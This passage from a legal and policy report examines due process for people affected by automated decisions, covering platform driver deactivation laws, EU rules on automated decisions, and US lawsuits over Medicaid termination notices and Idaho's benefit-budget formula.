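The dissent also argued that the ordinance restricts only what a policy may say, since it contains no separate ban on deactivating someone for reasons unrelated to safety or efficiency. This reading is hard to accept because the company must show that the worker violated its policy, and the policy must relate to safe and efficient operations. A company that deactivated someone for an unrelated reason would break one of these requirements. The required text is therefore part of a rule about when a company may deactivate people, as the majority held.

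Uber and Instacart asked the Ninth Circuit to reconsider its ruling, and Seattle opposed the request, according to Law360's *Seattle Fights Uber, Instacart Bid To Undo 9th Circ. Gig Ruling*.

### New York City and the companies' contracts

Uber challenged New York City's rideshare law under a different part of the Constitution. The New York City Council's *NYC Council Introduction 276* (2024) summarizes the bill that became Local Law 52 of 2026. It allowed a company to deactivate a driver only for just cause, for a genuine economic reason or because another law required it. The driver could dispute the deactivation with the company or ask the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection to investigate. In its complaint, Uber called the investigation a "kangaroo court" because it would presume every deactivation wrongful and put the whole burden of proof on the company, Quartz (2026)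 reports. Uber also claimed that the law violated its own right to due process, according to Insurance Journal's *Uber Sues New York City Over ‘Reckless’ Driver Protection Law* (2026).

Judge Gregory Woods blocked the law on July 21, 2026, a week before it was due to take effect, Wiessner (2026) reports in *Uber, Lyft Win Court Block on NYC Law Requiring Notice Before Firing*. The Contracts Clause of the Constitution restricts laws that impair existing contracts. Woods found that Uber and Lyft would probably succeed in showing that the law severely impaired their agreements with drivers, and that it protected "a narrow class of drivers" without advancing a broader social or economic interest.

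Many labor laws would be legally vulnerable if protecting one occupation were enough to make a law suspect, but New York's law also had an unusual retroactive feature. It could have required companies to take back drivers they had deactivated since 2019 without the new notice, and Uber counted more than 12,000 who might apply. Because the clause protects only contracts that already exist when a law passes, a city could reduce the risk by not reopening old deactivations and by applying its rules to agreements signed later. Unions and workers' advocates have asked the federal appeals court for New York to lift the block, according to Law360's *Unions Urge 2nd Circ. To Back Reviving Uber, Lyft Driver Law*.

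The council passed a similar law for food delivery workers in December 2025. The Race to the Bottom reports that it requires just cause or an economic reason, a written explanation and an appeals process ending in independent arbitration. That commentary gives the notice period as 14 days in most cases, while CBS News' *New York City Council expected to pass bill offering protections* reported 120 days before permanent removal.

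### The companies' case for acting first

Uber and Lyft argue that New York City's law would force them to keep dangerous drivers on the road, including people accused of sexual misconduct, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Lyft, Uber sue New York City to block driver retention law* (2026). However, the law would allow immediate deactivation over such accusations. The argument is more persuasive about what happens after deactivation. An assault in a car may have no witnesses except the driver and the passenger. If the company must show that the assault more likely than not happened, it may have to take back a driver it thinks has a one in three chance of being guilty.

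Let p be the probability that the accusation is true, H the harm of keeping a dangerous driver and L the harm of removing an innocent one. Removing the driver does less expected harm than keeping them when

p × H > (1 − p) × L, which is the same as p > L / (L + H)

If H is nine times L, the company should remove the driver whenever p is above 10 percent. A more-likely-than-not standard sets the threshold at 50 percent, which minimizes harm only if H and L are equal. In this invented example, acting on fairly weak evidence minimizes the total harm to passengers and drivers.

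But the driver bears most of L by losing the income. If the company counts L as nearly zero, its threshold also falls to nearly zero and it will deactivate people on almost no evidence, which is a good reason to have someone else set the standard. It also helps to treat suspensions differently from permanent bans, because two weeks without work harms an innocent driver much less than losing the account for good. Weak evidence can justify a suspension during an investigation without justifying a permanent ban. Seattle's rule on egregious misconduct allows a company to suspend a driver while it investigates, before deciding on a permanent ban.

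Uber has also objected to giving drivers under investigation riders' comments, ratings and complaints about them. Quartz reports that Uber thinks this could endanger riders' privacy and help fraudsters avoid detection. The privacy concern is serious because a driver who learns the date and place of a complaint can often work out who made it, and may know where that person lives. But without those details, an innocent driver may be unable to show that the trip never happened. A neutral reviewer who sees the whole file can ease this conflict. Washington has a panel that could do this, but it cannot hear assault cases, where the conflict is most severe.

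The argument about fraud depends on what the company would have to reveal. Publishing the exact signals that trigger a flag could help people avoid detection, but telling a driver that the company thinks a license is fake would help a forger very little. With that information, the Chicago-area driver with the valid paper license would have known what to prove.

### Leaving the procedure to bargaining

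Illinois has left most of the details to negotiation. Its *Transportation Network Driver Labor Relations Act*, which the governor signed on August 7, 2026, lets rideshare drivers choose an organization to bargain for them across the industry. The resulting agreement must cover appeals, representation, written notice of specific reasons, and a standard for reactivating drivers who did not violate the policy, but both sides can agree to waive any of these subjects.

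Until an agreement takes effect, the act gives drivers no general right to appeal a deactivation. It does forbid companies from deactivating drivers in retaliation for filing a complaint under the act. A driver who alleges retaliation must bring the charge within six months and has the burden of proof, whereas in Seattle the company has to justify the deactivation.

To win recognition, an organization must sign up 30 percent of active drivers or win an election. Reaching an agreement could then take about 14 months. If the organization and the companies cannot agree, 210 days must pass before either can declare an impasse. Mediation can then take about 60 days and arbitration 90, and the state has another 60 to approve the result. Once the state approves an agreement, Chicago and other cities cannot regulate the subjects it covers.

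The act also leaves each company with exclusive control over its algorithm, which no agreement can remove. An agreement could therefore let a driver appeal a mistaken flag but probably could not require the company to change the software that produced it. Bargaining may still have an advantage over a fixed statute, because an organization that represents drivers in many appeals can notice repeated mistakes and raise them with the companies.

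Massachusetts and California have similar laws, according to *New Illinois Law Continues Momentum for Rideshare Sectoral Bargaining* by the Center for American Progress, an advocacy group that supports them. In May 2026, Massachusetts certified a union to represent about 70,000 drivers, and the union can now bargain for a contract. Colorado's 2024 rideshare law, Senate Bill 24-075, requires less of companies. They must have a deactivation policy and let drivers request reconsideration, but they review their own decisions.

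### Article 22 and what counts as a decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to both welfare offices and platforms. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Stopping a welfare payment has such an effect, and closing a platform account that someone relies on for their main income very likely does too.

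There are three exceptions. An organization may decide automatically if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorizes it. In the contract and consent cases, the person can obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorizes automated decisions must contain suitable safeguards, so a welfare claimant's rights depend partly on what the national legislature wrote. Organizations generally have a month to respond to a request and must be able to show that they complied. Article 22 does not require them to keep paying in the meantime.

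It also does not define a wrongful decision or set anything like a just cause standard, so a platform could have an employee reconsider a deactivation and confirm it for a reason that Seattle prohibits.

An organization can try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve the computer's output, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal refused to accept largely symbolic human involvement in a 2023 case against Uber. Companies can also try to avoid it by dividing the work, with one producing a score and another acting on it. The EU's Court of Justice considered that arrangement in its *SCHUFA* ruling of December 2023.

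SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that someone will repay a debt. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA for information about her score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

The judges held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise, they reasoned, there would be a gap in people's protection, because the lender might not know how the score worked, and SCHUFA, which did know, would have made no decision for her to contest.

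The same reasoning could apply to a vendor that supplies fraud scores to a benefits office or identity checks to a platform, even if an employee gives the final approval. The affected person could then assert rights against the company that understands the software, including the right to meaningful information about its logic, which the Court of Justice explained in its 2025 *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling. But the Court did not specify in *SCHUFA* how much reliance is enough. An official who rejects nearly everyone with a bad score draws strongly on it, while one who overrides the score half the time may not. A claimant cannot tell from a single rejection letter which kind of official handled the case, and would need records of how the office treats other people's scores.

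### Human decisions under the Platform Work Directive

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a platform worker's account. This avoids the argument over whether these decisions, the most serious ones about platform workers, are solely automated. The rule covers self-employed workers as well as employees, so a platform cannot escape it by calling its drivers independent contractors.

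The platform must give written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect, which is less warning than Seattle's 14 days. The worker can then request a review, and the platform must reply in writing, with adequate reasons, within two weeks. If the decision violated the worker's rights, the platform must correct it promptly or, when that is impossible, pay compensation. It must also take steps to prevent similar decisions, if necessary by changing the software or abandoning it.

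Unlike Washington's law, the directive does not exclude alleged assault or fraud from review. But it excludes self-employed people who count as business users under a separate EU regulation, which has its own rules on account closures. Its main weakness is that the platform conducts the review. It has no equivalent of Washington's panel, and a worker who loses has to find an outside court or dispute body.

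EU countries had until December 2, 2026, to put the directive into national law. A directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies, so a driver in a country that has not done so cannot enforce the directive directly against Uber, although national courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can. Article 22 of the GDPR binds platforms without national legislation, so the driver can use it in the meantime.

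### A right to an explanation under the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers some decisions that Article 22 does not. It applies when an organization bases a decision on the output of a high-risk AI system, even if a person made the final choice. The act's high-risk categories include systems for judging eligibility for public benefits and for deciding whether to end a working relationship. If the decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the organization to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 gives no right to have the decision changed, so the person has to appeal under another law, using the explanation.

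People may have to wait to use even this right. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the main duties for these high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties but relies on the same definition of high risk, so an agency or platform that receives a request before that date could argue that the right does not apply yet. The amendment did not change Article 22 of the GDPR, although the European Commission had proposed rewording that article in a separate bill in November 2025.

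## What a notice must tell the person

Every right described so far, from a welfare hearing to a platform's two-week review, depends on the person learning of the decision in time and understanding what to dispute. The US Supreme Court set a loose constitutional minimum in *Mullane v. Central Hanover Bank* (1950), which required notice "reasonably calculated" to inform people of a proceeding and let them object. Federal Medicaid rules are more specific. A state that intends to end someone's coverage must tell them the action and its effective date, the specific reasons and regulations behind it, their right to a hearing, and the circumstances in which coverage continues during an appeal.

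### What each part is for

| Part of the notice | What the person cannot do without it |
|---|---|
| Delivery to the right place, in time | Respond at all before the deadline |
| The decision, whom it affects and when it takes effect | Tell which family member is losing coverage, or refill a prescription first |
| The facts the agency relied on | Spot a wrong figure and send proof of the right one |
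| The specific rule | Check whether the facts lead to that result |
| The part that software played | Ask for someone to redo the calculation by hand |
| How to appeal, and by when | File with the right office in time |
| How to keep benefits meanwhile | Avoid months without income or coverage, even in a case they win |

The facts and the rule are much more useful together. Suppose a letter tells a mother only that her income is too high. She knows what she earns but not what the state counted or what limit it applied, so she cannot tell whether to appeal. If the letter adds that the state counted $2,400 a month for a household of two, against a limit of $2,300, she can see at once that it has left out her second child. (These figures are invented.)

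The Medicaid rules do not require a state to disclose what part software played in a decision. A statement that a computer made the decision is useful only alongside the facts and the rule, because on its own it gives the person nothing to rebut. For example, a lawyer who sees the same odd result in several computer-generated letters has reason to suspect a shared fault.

Agencies can easily assume that a notice arrived. In *Jones v. Flowers* (2006), the Supreme Court held that a state whose letter comes back undelivered must take further reasonable steps, if practical, before selling someone's house for unpaid taxes. But a letter may never come back if software filled in the wrong address, as it did for DiJuana Davis in Tennessee. A message also won't come back if it is sent to an online account that the person has stopped checking, which was a problem with Michigan's unemployment fraud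 notices.

### Tennessee's notices and the software behind them

*A.M.C. v. Smith*, a class action over Tennessee's Medicaid program, TennCare, tested most of these parts. On August 26, 2024, after a five-day trial, Judge Waverly Crenshaw of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee ruled at least partly for the enrollees on ten of fifteen questions. His *Memorandum Opinion* (2024) discusses at length TEDS, the eligibility software that TennCare launched in March 2019.

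TennCare covers about 1.7 million people, each of whom must fit at least one of dozens of eligibility categories. About 80 percent are children, pregnant women or parents, and one method of calculating income applies to all of them. Categories based on age, blindness or disability have other rules, and some depend on a person's history. One such category protects people who once received Social Security and Supplemental Security Income (SSI) in the same month and later lost the SSI. They keep Medicaid if they would still qualify for SSI without the cost-of-living increases in their Social Security since then. A program that checked only their current income would reject them.

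Crenshaw found that programming errors and design defects had kept TEDS from consistently considering every category, even when TennCare had the necessary information. Some of the overlooked categories were for disabled people, so he held that the state had also violated the Americans with Disabilities Act. TennCare knew about the errors and took months to fix them, according to *Case Explainer* (Grusin and Edwards, 2024), a summary by lawyers at the National Health Law Program, which helped bring the case.

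TennCare's notices assured people that it had considered all bases of eligibility, all program rules and all the facts. Crenshaw found this misleading. The assurance was arguably worse than none, because people who suspected they belonged in another eligibility category would conclude that the state had already checked.

TennCare cited a 95-page chapter of its regulations instead of a specific rule. Crenshaw held that this violated both the Medicaid Act and due process. He found that TennCare had known for more than three years that it was supposed to cite a specific regulation. TennCare's *State's Post-Trial Brief* (2024) defended the old citation as lawful and argued that the issue was moot because TennCare no longer used it. In an earlier opinion in the case, *A.M.C. et al v. Smith*, the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee noted evidence that some reasons for denial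 came with no explanation and others with only a vague one.

TennCare's notices also left out an easy way to fix many terminations. People who lost coverage because they had not returned requested information could send it within 90 days and have their coverage restored retroactively, without winning an appeal or even showing that the state had made a mistake. Crenshaw held that omitting this violated due process, as did failing to explain that people could ask for an exception if they had good cause for missing a deadline.

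TennCare also screened each appeal for a "valid factual dispute" and refused a hearing to anyone who did not raise one. Grusin and Edwards, who were on the winning side, write that people had to prove at the outset that they would win. Crenshaw also found that the policy denied people hearings they were due.

A state has some reason to screen appeals, since federal rules let it refuse a hearing when the only issue is a change in the law that automatically affects a whole group. But a screen for factual disputes can miss errors caused by faulty software. A disabled widow in a category that TEDS overlooked might agree with every fact in her file and object only that the program never applied the right rule. If the notice had also left out the facts, she would have had to dispute facts she had never seen.

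TennCare's written policy accepted non-delivery of a notice as good cause for a late appeal, but in practice TennCare turned away people who said they had never received the notice. It did not tell them that they might need evidence, which is hard to find when a letter never arrives. Several witnesses testified credibly that they would have kept their coverage, or regained it sooner, if TennCare had given them an exception or a hearing.

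The enrollees lost on the other five questions. They failed to prove that Tennessee lacked any system for accommodating disabled people, that its in-person help for them was inadequate, or that it had broken a duty to hold hearings within 90 days. They also lost their challenges to the wording of an instruction to describe the reasons for an appeal and the facts supporting it, and of older notices that offered a hearing only to people who thought TennCare had made a "mistake about a fact." Together with the ruling on the screen, these rulings suggest that an agency may ask people to explain their appeals but may not refuse them a hearing they are owed because the explanation is weak.

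The ruling settled only whether Tennessee had broken the law. Crenshaw put off deciding whether the state could afford an injunction and ordered both sides to try mediation. The Tennessee Justice Center, which represents the enrollees, said that if mediation failed, the court would hold a hearing on the remedy, and appeals might follow.

### Reasons detailed enough to check

Alaska used an assessment tool to reduce people's hours of Medicaid personal care. In *Baker v. State* (2008), the Alaska Supreme Court held that the state's notices violated due process because they did not explain the reductions well enough for recipients to detect mistakes. Such explanations matter for statistical formulas such as Idaho's because recipients may know everything about their own condition and still not know why their hours fell.

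In Florida, *Chianne D. v. Harris* raised the same issue for decisions about income, on a far larger scale. The state had ended Medicaid for about 1.2 million people in the class. According to the fact sheet *FHJP Court Victory* (2026), the state argued that the law presumes people know the rules, and that anyone who wanted details could ask the call center or a local office. The Florida Health Justice Project, which published the fact sheet, brought the case with the National Health Law Program. But Avery, DeBriere and colleagues (2026) report in *Case Explainer* that the call center blocked 54 percent of calls and that the state's online accounts were no more informative.

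On January 6, 2026, Judge Marcia Morales Howard ruled against Florida over the notices it sent to people dropped from Medicaid. The notices were too vague and confusing to show what the state was doing and to whom, which was enough for Florida to lose. Howard also rejected the state's position that a standard form without personal details gives adequate reasons. According to WUSF's *Federal judge rules Florida violated due process of residents dropped from Medicaid* (2026), she required reasons detailed enough for people to assess whether the decision is accurate and whether to appeal.

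Howard's injunction bars Florida from ending a class member's coverage because of income without first disclosing the figures it used. On appeal, the Florida Agency for Health Care Administration argued in its *Appellants' Opening Brief* (2026) that due process does not require case-specific findings or calculations. The Eleventh Circuit upheld her ruling on November 4, 2026, and left the injunction in place, according to the National Health Law Program's *Chianne D. et al v. Jason Weida, Middle District of Florida*.

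Much of the evidence that people misunderstood Florida's Medicaid termination notices comes from the lawsuit, so it cannot show what share of recipients were confused. But Venkatasubban (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds ruling that Florida's Medicaid termination notices were unconstitutional* that the state's own employees sometimes could not tell whose coverage was ending or why. Their confusion is hard to blame on recipients' poor reading skills or lack of effort.

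Florida has since had to send corrective notices to class members who had lost coverage over income and not regained it, and it had done so by May 1, 2026, according to the Florida Agency for Health Care Administration's *Defendants' Notice of Compliance* (2026). The Florida Health Justice Project's *Florida said it couldn't fix confusing Medicaid notices* puts the number at nearly one million and adds that the notices still have significant problems. Howard also ordered the state to report every 30 days, starting in August, how many people had requested hearings, regained coverage while they waited, and had their requests resolved. Those reports can show how many people ask for a hearing after a second, more specific letter, but not whether a clear first letter would have produced as many requests.

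### When coverage has already ended

Gillian Filyaw had been on Medicaid in Nebraska since 2020. In April 2024 the state wrote to tell her that her income was too high and her coverage would end. The letter mentioned a conference and an appeal but did not clearly explain the decision, according to *From "Past" to Present* (2025) by the Liberty Justice Center, which supported Filyaw in the US Supreme Court. She sued for herself and a proposed class of more than 22,000 people.

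The Eighth Circuit, the region's federal appeals court, never decided whether the letter was adequate. Under the Eleventh Amendment, people generally cannot sue a state in federal court without its consent. An exception, named after *Ex parte Young* (1908), lets them sue state officials to stop an ongoing violation of federal law. ElderLawAnswers' *State Medicaid Officials Immune from Federal Claim* reports that the Eighth Circuit upheld the dismissal of Filyaw's lawsuit on August 27, 2025, because she had not alleged an ongoing violation. Her coverage had already ended. One judge dissented and would have let the case continue, according to Nebraska Appleseed's *8th Circuit Court of Appeals Upholds Dismissal of Nebraska Medicaid Enrollee's Lawsuit*.

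In her *Petition* (2025), Filyaw asked the Supreme Court whether a person alleges an ongoing violation when she claims that officials are depriving her of property without due process. Nebraska replied in its *Brief* (2025) that the Eighth Circuit had applied the established test, and that Filyaw had neither described a continuing violation nor asked for a forward-looking remedy in her complaint.

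Under the Eighth Circuit's approach, a federal court may be unable to help someone who realizes what has happened only after coverage ends, and a vague notice makes that more likely. Including plaintiffs who have not yet lost coverage may partly solve this problem. The classes in Tennessee and Florida included such people, so the judges had future violations to prevent. Another option is to sue in state court, where *Baker* began and where the Eleventh Amendment does not apply, although states may have other immunities there.

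### What it costs to print the reasons

Eligibility software has to compare a person's income with a limit to decide that they earn too much, so both numbers are already in the system. The question is what it costs to put them in a letter. Florida is a demanding test because it has used the same mainframe to determine eligibility and generate notices for 35 years, according to the State of Florida's *Motion to Stay Injunction Pending Appeal* (2026). The state had every reason to emphasize the expense when it asked Howard to suspend her injunction. She set out its estimates in the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order on Motion to Stay* (2026).

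| Task | Florida's estimate |
|---|---|
| Revising the termination notices | 2,368 hours, $370,899.84 |
| Creating the corrective notices | 824 hours, $116,686.64 |
| Mailing the corrective notices | $936,000 |
| Pausing income-based terminations, first month | $14 million to $16 million |
| Pausing them for six months | Well over $300 million |

Revising the notices costs about 31 cents for each of the 1.2 million people in the class, and adding personal figures alone would cost less. Howard observed that Florida did not claim that including these figures would add significantly to the time or expense, and that fixing the confusing layout seemed to be the harder job.

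The Mathews test can take into account the revision's $370,900 cost. Florida estimated that covering all 1.2 million people again would cost well over $300 million or $400 million a month, or at least $250 to $333 per person. At that value, the revision is worth its cost if it prevents one month of wrongly lost coverage for about 1,100 to 1,500 people, roughly one in a thousand. This calculation includes only what the state pays for coverage, not the harm to someone who goes without treatment.

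The pause was Florida's largest expense. Its cost grows quickly because people who would have lost coverage in the first month are still covered in the second, when more people join them. If each month adds $15 million to the monthly bill, the total after *n* months is $15 million × *n*(*n* + 1)/2. That is $45 million after two months and $315 million after six, which fits the state's estimate. Ten people working 40 hours a week could complete 2,368 hours of work in about six weeks, although testing and budget approval would take longer.

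Howard accepted that Florida could not recover the money if it won its appeal, but said the state could limit the cost by working faster. She also found that the state had known about the flaws since at least 2018. She extended the deadline for the corrective notices but refused to suspend the injunction. A state that rewrites its notices before a judge blocks them still pays for the programming, but it avoids having to stop using them. Florida had long described the fix as difficult and costly, but it sent new notices within months of the order, according to *Florida said it couldn't fix confusing Medicaid notices* (Venkatasubban, 2026).

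More information can also make a letter harder to use, so an agency has to choose what to include. The National Health Law Program's *Amended PI Proposed Order* (2024), which the plaintiffs submitted in the Florida case, contains a short model notice. The notice gives the person's countable monthly income and the income limit, or another specific reason, such as no longer living with a child under 18. It also lists the categories that Florida covers, including people with disabilities and people with breast or cervical cancer.

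The model also includes a sentence saying that, according to the state's records, the person is not eligible in any other category. The same kind of assurance was false in Tennessee. The list makes this assurance less dangerous, because a reader with cancer can see that a category might fit and ask about it. Printing what the system had recorded for each relevant fact would help even more. If Michigan had told Marie Noon that its software did not list her as disabled, she would have known what to correct.

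A notice that lists the recorded facts helps a person find an error only if they can recognize it. Most people know their household size and whether they have a disability, but not whether a program has applied the right income formula. If the formula is wrong, the result can be wrong even when the listed facts are accurate, and the person will need to see the formula to prove the error.

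## Disclosure of the formula and the data behind it

In July 2011, Idaho told adults with developmental disabilities that it was cutting their Medicaid budgets, which pay for help that lets them live at home instead of in an institution. The state called its reasons "trade secrets" and refused to disclose its formula, according to *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a page by the ACLU of Idaho, which represents the participants. The Associated Press (2016) reported that officials later offered to share the information with the 12 residents who were suing if they kept it confidential. The residents refused. Their case became a class action for everyone in the program, and it shows in unusual detail how a state built a benefits formula and what information people needed to challenge it.

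### One participant's budget sheet

Each year an assessor visited the participant, spoke to a guardian or relative, and filled in a form about the participant's needs. The assessor then typed the answers into a program called the budget tool, which assigned a dollar amount to each. The choices for toileting were independence, supervision, assistance and total support, and total support brought more money than assistance. The US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) gives part of the 2011–12 calculation for a plaintiff known as K.C.

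| Line | Amount | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Constant (the starting amount) | $24,476.75 | $24,476.75 |
| Age | −$3,190.68 | $21,286.07 |
| Living situation | +$8,881.87 | $30,167.94 |

The software went on adding and subtracting amounts in the same way until it reached her budget for the year. The formula is therefore a sum, in which some of the amounts are negative:

budget = constant + amount for answer 1 + amount for answer 2 + …

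With this sheet, K.C. or someone helping her could check that the assessor had recorded her age and living situation correctly and that the figures added up. They could also compare it with the previous year's sheet to find the line that had changed. A mistake about where she lived could shift her budget by thousands of dollars, and an official could correct it with simple arithmetic.

The sheet did not explain why someone of K.C.'s age should get $3,190.68 less. Idaho had built the tool from past participants' assessments and the claims Medicaid had paid for them, so the amounts seem to reflect what the state used to spend on people with similar answers, who may have needed more. If Idaho had long given too little help to people in one living situation, a formula fitted to its past spending would continue the shortfall, even if every entry on the sheet was accurate. To find such a fault,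 K.C. would have needed the data behind the amounts and some test of whether the budgets met people's needs.

### How Idaho built the tool

The participants' lawyers got much of this information by questioning state employees under oath. Idaho started with 3,512 records from 2009 and 2010 and lost most of them.

| Stage | Records left | Share of the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original records | 3,512 | 100% |
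| After the state discarded plainly erroneous records | About 2,212 | 63% |
| After it removed Medicaid numbers that matched nothing in its systems | About 1,569 | 45% |
| After it removed other incomplete or unbelievable records | 998 | 28% |
| Records the statistical software could use | 733 | 21% |

One of the unbelievable records gave a participant a budget of $24 million. The software could not use the last 265 records because they lacked crucial assessment data, but the state did not find out why at the time. Judge B. Lynn Winmill wrote that 66 percent of the original sample had gone unused, but the share calculated from the record counts is 79 percent. His figure is correct only for the 2,212 records left after the first discard.

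Idaho argued that 733 records were still enough to be statistically significant, which is reasonable as far as random error goes. Random error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so using 733 records instead of 3,512 makes it about 2.2 times as large, which may be tolerable. But the argument also assumes that the missing records resemble the remaining ones, and they differed in at least one respect. The state's own analyst found that the region around Caldwell was substantially underrepresented, which he attributed to a change in how it kept its database. A larger sample with the same gap would have the same bias. Winmill also thought that so many known errors suggested there were others nobody had found.

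State employees expected the tool to give some people too little. A program manager estimated that about 15 percent of the roughly 3,600 participants, or 540 people, might need more than it gave them, while the analyst put the share with inadequate budgets at up to 10 percent, or 360 people. Idaho answered that the average participant used less than their full budget, but Winmill pointed out that this could be true while hundreds of people had too little. For example, if 90 people out of 100 get $2,000 more than they need and the other ten get $10,000 less than they need, the average budget is $800 too high even though ten people cannot pay for all their care.

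Idaho had once offered a reconsideration, in which a person reviewed the tool's figure, and 62 percent of reconsidered budgets went up afterward. The state then abolished this step. The 62 percent is best read as the share of reviewed budgets that were raised, not the formula's overall error rate, and it is compatible with the employees' estimates. If a quarter of participants had their budgets reconsidered and 62 percent of those got more, about 15 percent of all participants would have received an increase. But a state that expects its formula to fail one person in ten needs a way to find those people, and Idaho had removed one that often led to a higher budget.

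Idaho had not replaced the reconsideration with testing. It had never checked how many people received too little, and had not recalculated the tool every year, although it knew it needed to. The program manager testified that the state had intended to test the tool but stopped on legal advice during the lawsuit.

### What the 2016 ruling required

Idaho argued that calculating a lower budget did not deprive anyone of property. The Ninth Circuit rejected this argument in 2015, according to Willamette Law Online's *K.W. v. Armstrong*, so due process applied to the tool's output. On March 28, 2016, Winmill ruled that the tool was so unreliable that it took benefits away arbitrarily. The two sides' experts disagreed about how to fix it, so he ordered the state to develop a plan with the participants' lawyers to improve the tool and test it regularly. He ordered three other plans because the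 appeals process was too weak to catch the tool's mistakes.

One of them dealt with the standard for winning an appeal. A participant had to show that they needed a higher budget for "health and safety," but neither the legislature nor the agency had defined the phrase, so the manager who reviewed appeals used her own judgment. Due process requires *ascertainable standards*, meaning written criteria clear enough that people know what they have to prove and officials cannot decide arbitrarily. Winmill ordered Idaho to define the phrase and describe the documents that would satisfy it. He expected this to cost little because clear standards would make hearings quicker. A full copy of the formula would not have solved this problem, because getting more than the formula allowed depended on a standard that nobody had written down.

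Idaho also had to start giving reasons when it denied an appeal at the first review, where it had previously told people only that they had lost. Winmill wanted better reasons in the budget notice too. The state's latest draft let an assessor tick one box to report having "observed or verified" a change in the person's abilities. The tick did not show whether the assessor had seen the change, read about it in a document or heard about it from someone else, which a participant would need to know to dispute it.

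Another plan had to ensure that a competent person had agreed to help each participant before the state reviewed an appeal or confirmed a cut. Almost 39 percent of participants had no legal guardian or conservator. Penny Klossner, who coordinated services for people in the program, testified that most of her clients could not read the notice, let alone gather evidence. They would need help to use a formula even if the state disclosed it.

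Even skilled lawyers needed a lot of time. Winmill awarded the participants' lawyers $400,234.26 for four years of work, which included investigating the tool, disputing the notices and winning in the Ninth Circuit. Nobody contesting a single budget could pay for that much work. The state objected to paying for the investigation, but Winmill found that understanding the tool had been crucial to the winning arguments.

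### Weighing a publisher's secrets against errors

The remaining plan concerned a copyrighted booklet called the Scales of Independent Behavior–Revised, or SIB-R. Assessors used it to score how well a person managed tasks such as copying a circle or asking for food, and how serious any harmful behavior was. They copied the scores by hand from many pages onto worksheets and added them up. A few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. Participants could look at particular questions and answers but could not copy them, and the state would not allow the booklet at a hearing.

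The publisher, Houghton Mifflin Harcourt, said that copying would cause it substantial losses and that people would learn how to answer. Winmill weighed these harms under the Mathews test and gave more weight to the risk of error, because participants could not show that an assessor had added the points wrongly if the hearing officer was not allowed to see the scoring page. He thought the state could largely protect the publisher by disclosing only the scoring pages and worksheets, under a *protective order* restricting how recipients could use them.

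Coaching is a more serious concern than sales. Idaho assessed participants every year, so someone who saw a completed booklet after one assessment could prepare for the next. But assessors also looked at medical records and watched the person, which limited how much rehearsing answers could help. The state could also check suspicious changes from year to year, whereas an honest participant with a wrong score had no way to prove the error without seeing the booklet.

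Idaho's own claim to secrecy was much weaker, because it had built the budget tool for a public program and had no sales to protect. It eventually agreed to let participants and the public inspect and copy its budget methods, models and tools, including future ones. It could redact only information that would identify people or that the law otherwise protected. The wider settlement, which the two sides signed in 2016 and Winmill approved in January 2017, also entitled participants to copies of their completed booklets and the scores entered into the software, though they had to sign a form warning them about copyright. In *About the KW Lawsuit*, the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare still tells people how to request their booklet and offers to pay a trained representative to help with an appeal.

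### A second tool and a secret manual

The settlement also required Idaho to replace the tool, with a goal of doing so within 24 months. The department promises on its page that, in the meantime, each person's budget will stay at the highest level they have received since July 1, 2011. As the replacement, the state chose the Supports Intensity Scale–Adult Version (SIS-A), published by the American Association on Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities (AAIDD). The assessor discusses 49 items with the participant and rates each from 0 to 4 for the type of support needed, how often it is needed, and for how much of the day.

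The new method was more open than the old one in most respects. The ACLU of Idaho's *Important Documents* lists the scores for each budget level, the budget ranges and the draft rules. Participants could read all of these before the state used the tool to set anyone's budget. The state's proposed notice would have given people every rating, the rating key, and the hours and hourly rates used to calculate their budget. But AAIDD would not let participants see the user's manual, which told assessors what to consider when rating each item.

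In August 2023, Magistrate Judge Candy Dale of the US District Court for the District of Idaho refused to let Idaho withhold the manual. In her *Memorandum Decision and Order*, she called the assessment a "black box" because participants could see some inputs and outputs but not how it worked. Much of what participants lacked was guidance for a human judgment, rather than the secret code that the phrase suggests. A participant might be able to recompute a budget correctly from a rating of 2 and still need the manual to argue that the rating should have been 3.

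The participants wanted to see the manual on request after learning of a reduction, and were willing to sign a copyright form. They had not asked Idaho to publish it. Dale held that participants facing a reduction might need all or part of the manual to question the assessor effectively. Alternatively, she suggested, Idaho could provide independent assessors who had the manual and could testify for participants. Idaho offered a second assessment instead, but she doubted it would do more than postpone the problem. If the second assessor reached a different rating, the participant would still not know which assessor had followed the instructions. Meanwhile, AAIDD was selling the manual on its website. It had a policy on who was qualified to buy the manual but did not require buyers to certify that they were qualified.

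AAIDD refused to show participants the manual "under any circumstances" and let its contract expire on June 30, 2023. In March 2024, the court let Dale's ruling stand, according to the ACLU of Idaho's *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool* (2025). Idaho then had to find another tool.

Winmill did not blame the state for choosing the SIS-A. According to the US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision & Order* (2025), a working group that included the participants' lawyers had compared three tools, and apparently nobody foresaw a dispute over the manual. But he held the state in contempt for missing a June 2022 deadline. The terms of federal pandemic funding would have complicated the change by making Idaho run the old and new assessments side by side, so the state had waited instead of asking him for more time. He ordered it to pay the participants' lawyers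 for a year of monitoring. After more than thirteen years on the case, he wrote that "federal courts aren't at their best when supervising complex settlement agreements."

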